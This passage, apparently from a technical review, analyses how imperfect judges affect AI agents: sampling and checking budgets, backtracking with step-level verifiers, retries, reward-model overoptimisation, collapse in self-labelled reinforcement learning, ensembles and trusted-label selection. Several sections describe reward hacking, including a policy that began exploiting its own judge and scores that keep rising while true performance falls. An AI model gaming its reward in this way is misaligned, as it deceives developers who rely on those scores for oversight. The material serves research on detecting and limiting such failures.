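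At the small budget, the main problem is that the system may not draw a correct answer. At the larger budget, the system is already close to the single-verdict ceiling, so better checking helps more than additional samples.

Iyengar's method, SPLIT, makes this choice using a pilot, typically 8 to 64 samples per task with trusted labels. From the pilot, it estimates how difficulty varies, how often the judge errs and how much its errors repeat. It then predicts the success of every allowed combination of models, samples and checks, and picks the best. On MATH-500, using one verdict per answer fell 0.1 percentage points short of the best choice in hindsight, and using nine fell 1.7 points short. On GPQA, the shortfalls were 2.6 points with one verdict and 3.8 with nine. SPLIT came within 0.1 points of the best choice on both benchmarks.

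SPLIT's plan depends on a pilot set of labelled attempts from the policy that the developer will deploy, and its predictions failed when a small pilot contained only much older agents. A simpler way to save computation requires no model of the judge. If the system would return a random accepted answer anyway, it can stop at the first acceptance, because further samples do not raise precision. In simulations on programming tasks, this used 5 to 25% less computation for about the same success.

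### Backtracking with a step-level judge

A step-level judge can guide an attempt in progress, but its errors can accumulate. If the judge leads the policy to take a wrong step 2% of the time, and the policy can never undo a step, only 36% of 50-step attempts avoid every such error.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies judges that estimate the value of a partial answer, such as its chance of ending in success. The usual method picks each step with probability proportional to the policy's probability times the judge's estimate. In one of the paper's examples, the judge's estimates are correct but arrive one step late. Because they don't help choose the current step, the method does no better than sampling without a judge. But the system can still use them to tell whether the previous step was a mistake, which is useful if it can go back.

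The VGB algorithm therefore treats generation as a random walk that can add a step or remove the last one. The weight for going back is the judge's estimate for the current partial answer. The weight for each possible next step is the policy's probability of that step times the judge's estimate after it. If the current estimate is 0.6 and the estimates after the next step also average 0.6, the walk goes back on half of its moves. If they average only 0.2, it goes back on three quarters. The walk is thus more likely to undo the last step when the judge rated the partial answer higher than its continuations.

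Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this walk reaches the intended distribution of answers if the judge's estimates are always within a constant factor of the true values and an exact check scores the finished answer. Judge errors within that factor then affect only how long the walk takes, which grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, or with the square after a small change to the algorithm. Without an exact final check, they prove only the weaker guarantee that typical good answers keep a reasonable probability of being produced. The first guarantee does not apply if the judge gives a promising partial answer a value of zero.

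The experiments were small, and the benefits mostly required extra computation. When a 500-million-parameter model wrote Python test cases, backtracking brought the distribution of their lengths closer to the target, with an error of 70 instead of 92, but made no clear difference to the types of data in them. To backtrack, computer-use agents would also have to restore an earlier state of the machine. *Agentic Reward Modeling* notes that snapshots are slow and take up storage, and that replaying the earlier actions may not lead to the same state.

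### When a retry helps

In a retry loop, the second attempt often replaces the first. Let p be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, g the chance that a retry succeeds after a real failure, and h the chance that it succeeds after the judge has wrongly rejected a success. One retry after each rejection changes the success rate by

(1 − p)(1 − FPR)g − p · FNR · (1 − h).

The first term counts real failures that the judge rejects and the retry fixes. The second counts successes that the judge rejects and the retry turns into failures. Retrying helps when the first term is larger.

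If the second attempt is a fresh, independent try at the same task, g and h both equal p, and the change becomes p(1 − p)J, so any judge with a positive J helps. Retries do harm when they are less likely to succeed than a fresh attempt, because the remaining tasks are hard or the agent starts from a state it has already changed. This fits the harm from false negatives that Pan and colleagues saw with Reflexion.

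In the earlier retry example, where both error rates are 0.2, g is 0.1 and h is zero, a retry helps only if the agent's initial success rate is below 29%. If the agent succeeds again on half of the tasks where its success was wrongly rejected, the limit rises to 44%. In later rounds, g is likely to fall because the easier failures are already fixed, so a loop that raises the success rate at first can later lower it.

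If the system can save the result of the first attempt, it can return the second only when the judge accepts it. A wrongly rejected success is then lost only if the judge also passes a failed retry. The last column of the table adds this option to the earlier example's totals for 1,000 tasks:

| Initial success rate | No retry | Retry replaces the first attempt | System keeps the retry only if the judge accepts it |
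|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150 | 188 | 198 |
| 50% | 500 | 440 | 512 |

On a live website, the system usually cannot restore the earlier state. It can instead get a second verdict and retry only if both verdicts reject the attempt. If the two verdicts' errors are independent, the totals are the same as in the last column. If the second verdict always repeats the first one's mistake, the totals return to 188 and 440, so the second verdict should be based on different evidence.

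## What happens over many rounds of optimising against the same judge?

Optimising against an imperfect judge usually improves a policy at first and makes it worse later, while the judge's scores keep rising. A fixed reward model keeps the same flaws, and training gradually shifts the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates. When the policy judges its own answers, the judge changes along with the policy, and training can make the judge worse.

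### A fixed reward model

Overoptimization is the decline in true performance under continued optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for human labels, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a policy against each one, and scored the results with the large model.

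They expressed the amount of optimisation as d = √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, the quantity that a KL penalty limits. For best-of-N, KL is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The true reward, relative to the start, followed two formulas:

- Best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the true reward under best-of-N peaks at d = 2, or about 150 samples, and would fall back to its starting level at d = 4, or about 24 million samples. Distances are not comparable between best-of-N and reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement.

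Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise alone does not readily explain the decline. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average, so optimisation is inefficient but never harmful.

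Methods such as DPO, which train without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the measure of true reward. The decline in win rates remained after correcting for length.

### How much optimisation the labels support

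Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move by at most K, measured as KL, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

This is because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by about √(2 ln n) standard deviations. More data therefore helps slowly. Even if every comparison is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises their upper bound by only 37%. The formula also suggests that ten times as many comparisons justify optimising further, by increasing K by about 2.3.

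Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and training smaller ones on its preferences. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 samples. With a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two.

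They then drew each label at random, with probabilities that depended on the difference in true reward, which flipped 33.6% of the labels. For the same reward model, the curve in √(ln M) still explained 95.1% of the variation, slightly less than the 95.4% explained by ln M. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, √(ln M) explained more than ln M, at 96.3% against 95.7%.

These percentages describe the shape of the curve, so they don't measure how much the noise reduced the reward. The noise was also relatively harmless, because labels flipped most often on close pairs and every pair was at least as likely to be labelled correctly as incorrectly. The experiments used best-of-N and an idealised reweighting of existing responses, so the formula remains untested in actual reinforcement learning.

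### When the policy labels its own answers

A policy can also train without an outside judge. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the policy answers each question several times, uses its most common answer as a pseudo-label, and receives a reward for every answer that matches. Like majority voting at inference, this works only when answers are short enough to compare.

A wrong pseudo-label has the same effect as the wrong reference answers that Zhu and Kang studied, except that the policy generates the pseudo-labels itself, so they change as it learns.

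He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that, under simplifying assumptions, this training concentrates the policy on whichever answer was most common at the start. In the ideal update with a KL penalty weight of 1, each round multiplies that answer's odds by e (about 2.7). If it starts at 40%, its probability rises to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three rounds, whether or not it is correct.

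In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, majority-vote training at first matched or exceeded training on correct answers. Later, the policy's answers to the same problem became more consistent while its accuracy fell. Other rewards based on the model's own confidence failed differently. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition.

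Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether the wrong pseudo-labels cause the collapse. They trained Qwen3 models on the same problems with correct labels, with majority-vote labels, and with majority-vote labels after removing the wrong ones. Performance under ordinary majority-vote training improved and then collapsed, and the labels had been getting less accurate before the sharp drop. Removing the wrong labels stabilised training. This required knowing the correct answers, so the experiment identifies the cause but is not a practical remedy.

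### Why more problems can cause collapse

He and colleagues found that majority-vote training stayed stable for 600 steps with 128 problems or fewer but became unstable with 512 or more. Training on small sets stayed stable even when nearly all the pseudo-labels were wrong. With 32 such problems, the policy learned the wrong answers but still improved on other benchmarks. They suggest that the policy memorises a few isolated answers without changing much else.

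Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more detailed explanation. In Ding's model, every problem has two possible answers, and the policy's log-odds of giving the first one are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

The term uᵢ affects only problem i, while v affects every problem, like a general preference for one answer. λ is the strength of this shared effect. With N problems, each uᵢ receives 1/N of the updates, but v receives updates from every problem.

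At first, half the problems favour each answer, so their effects on v cancel on average. A chance imbalance then moves v slightly, say towards the first answer. On undecided problems, this strengthens votes for the first answer and weakens votes against it, which moves v further. With three samples per problem, the shift grows until the policy gives its preferred answers a probability of about 79%, and shrinks after that.

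Adding problems makes each one slower to settle and gives the shared shift more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely above roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

problems, where δ is the size of the initial imbalance and G is smaller for policies that start out more confident. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial confidence of 62%, the threshold was about 540 problems. This resembles He and colleagues' result, but it isn't evidence for the theory because Ding chose the value of λ.

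Ding also trained small Transformers to say which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. In one design, changes that favoured the same answer on every problem cancelled out, and none of 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added back a strong effect shared across problems, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared effect can cause collapse, at least in networks of this kind.

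Predicting collapse before training was much less successful. For 154 combinations of network, settings and number of problems, Ding used measurements of the network taken before reinforcement learning to predict whether most runs would collapse. The predictions were right in 71% of cases, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. In 43 of the 44 errors, most runs collapsed after the network had been predicted to stay stable.

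The predictor was better at ranking the runs by risk than at estimating how likely they were to collapse. Given one run that collapsed and one that did not, it assigned the higher risk to the run that collapsed 87% of the time. But its average predicted risk was 46%, while 71% of the runs collapsed. One reason for the underestimate is that the strength of the shared effect changes during training.

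A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across problems stopped the networks from giving the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to chance because they learned another arbitrary rule. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so we don't know whether the same mechanism produced He and colleagues' threshold.

### A loop whose judge gets worse

A fixed judge gives the same kind of output the same verdict in every round, so its error rates can rise only because the policy produces more outputs that the judge gets wrong. In self-labelled training, the verdict on an unchanged answer can also change, because each update alters the vote that supplies the labels. Error rates measured before training may therefore soon be out of date, even for old outputs.

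A small example shows how such a loop can fail. In each round, a judge filters the policy's attempts, and the policy learns to reproduce the accepted ones in exactly the same proportions. Its new success rate is then the judge's precision. In terms of the odds of success,

new odds = old odds × (1 − FNR) / FPR.

Suppose the policy starts with a success rate of 10%. The judge's FNR stays at 0.2, but its FPR starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 each round as the judge increasingly makes the same mistakes as the policy. On an even mix of successes and failures, the judge's accuracy falls by five percentage points per round.

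| Round | FPR | Attempts the judge passes | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 35% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 49% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 61% | 49% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 70% | 56% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 76% | 59% |
| 6 | 0.8 | 80% | 59% |
| 7 | 0.9 | 84% | 56% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 89% | 51% |

Improvement stops in round 6, when the FPR equals 1 − FNR and Youden's J reaches zero. The turning point does not depend on the initial success rate. The pass rate keeps rising after that, so a developer who watches only the judge would see no problem. If the FPR had stayed at 0.3, the success rate would have reached 94% after five rounds.

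### Limiting drift and combining judges

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the weight of the KL penalty. The penalty therefore worked like stopping earlier and did not raise the best achievable reward, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *PIRA* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in later work, where limiting drift reduces reward hacking but often leaves possible improvements unused.

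For self-labelled training, He and colleagues tuned the KL penalty along with the sampling temperature, batch size and number of answers per question. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. The most stable combination only postponed collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

Ensembles address the judge's errors more directly by combining several reward models, for example by taking their lowest score. Like repeated verdicts at inference, this reduces independent errors but not shared ones, so continued optimisation can still favour outputs that every model overrates.

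*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles are more robust when their members come from separate pretraining runs than when they differ only in fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles do not prevent reward hacking, because all members share some failures. Disagreement among members is also a weak indicator of where the ensemble is wrong. The paper cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which using ensemble uncertainty to choose which examples to label worked no better than choosing them at random.

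### Retraining the judge on new outputs

Retraining lets the judge learn from the outputs that the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues derived the possible benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. Suppose the developer divides a total distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

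d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Using k rounds instead of one adds βd ln k to the reward, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. This gain comes from correcting the judge on unfamiliar outputs and doesn't reduce the loss from random noise, which α represents in the formula.

Taken literally, the formula predicts that four rounds would quadruple the highest achievable reward, so it must fail at some point. Gao and colleagues expect it to break down when the rounds become very short, and they did not test it.

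In the example above, suppose the developer retrains the judge after round 3, which brings its false positive rate back to 0.3, and the rate then rises as before. The success rate after round 6 would be 89% instead of 59%. Retraining requires trusted labels for the policy's recent outputs, not verdicts from the old judge.

Some training loops avoid the need for new labels by using tasks that are easier to check than to solve. He et al. had Qwen3 models combine given numbers to reach a target and then judge their own arithmetic. The policy and the judge were the same model, so both changed during training. For one model, the rewards became less accurate around step 200, as the policy began to exploit its judge. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, and true performance rose throughout.

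This result is encouraging, but the task was unusually easy to check. The improvement also depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from just over 60% to over 80% with either of two judging prompts, while the base model improved with only one. UI-Genie, the phone agent trained together with its reward model, is closer to the computer-use case but provides weaker evidence.

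### Buying a few trusted labels

A trusted label is worth most where it would change the update most. Wang and colleagues measure this with the corrective advantage gap,

gap = √(Σ(Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²),

where Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i under the correct label and Ãᵢ is its advantage under the pseudo-label. Suppose that of eight answers, four agree on a wrong result, three are right and one is wrong in another way. The gap is 5.3, because the correct label reverses the update for seven of the eight answers. If all eight are wrong and four agree, the gap is only 2.8. The correct label then gives every answer the same reward, so it stops a harmful update but teaches the policy nothing.

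Calculating the gap requires the correct answer, so Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, predicts it:

1. One small classifier estimates whether the majority answer is right. CARE keeps the pseudo-labels it trusts most, for 10 to 25% of the mathematics questions, and gives them less weight if they are less certain.
2. A second classifier predicts the gap for the remaining questions. CARE buys correct labels for those with the largest predicted gaps, up to 20% of all questions.
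3. CARE discards the other questions and updates the policy.
4. The new labels also train both classifiers, so they adapt as the policy changes.

The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. "Most uncertain" means the questions on which the policy's answers varied most.

| Training labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
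| 20% bought at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% bought for the most uncertain | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% bought for the largest true gaps | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE, 20% bought | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All labels correct | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Getting a random 20% of the labels hardly helped, and choosing the questions the policy was most uncertain about worked no better. A policy can be confidently wrong, and its uncertainty about a question does not show whether a label would correct the update.

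CARE benefits from discarding doubtful questions as well as from choosing better labels. It beat even selection by the true gap, because the other methods trained on pseudo-labels for every question they had not obtained a label for. When Wang and colleagues removed the pseudo-labels, those methods improved. Training only on correct labels for 20% of the questions can therefore be better than adding many unreliable labels.

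CARE also worked on logic puzzles and with another family of models, but all of the tasks had short answers. A developer of computer-use agents would have to estimate how reliable verdicts are on long attempts, which often have no common answer to vote on.

### Stopping on a trusted check

Early stopping keeps the initial gains if the developer can tell when the decline begins. The developer can't tell this from the judge's scores, which rose in both fixed-judge and self-labelled training while true performance fell. The developer needs held-out tasks with trusted results, and can then keep the version of the policy that does best on them. Early stopping in Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments also needed such tasks.

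He and colleagues compare models by the time until collapse, which they define as the step at which agreement between pseudo-rewards and true rewards drops below 1%. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers. Calculating this agreement requires correct labels, although they describe the measure as needing none. The measure is also a poor stopping rule, because most of the damage has happened by the time agreement falls that low.

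A small held-out check can miss the start of a decline. With 200 tasks and a success rate of 59%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is more than the drop in round 7 of the example. Comparing two versions of the policy on the same tasks reduces this uncertainty. But choosing the best of many versions favours lucky results, so the developer needs separate tasks to measure the final success rate.
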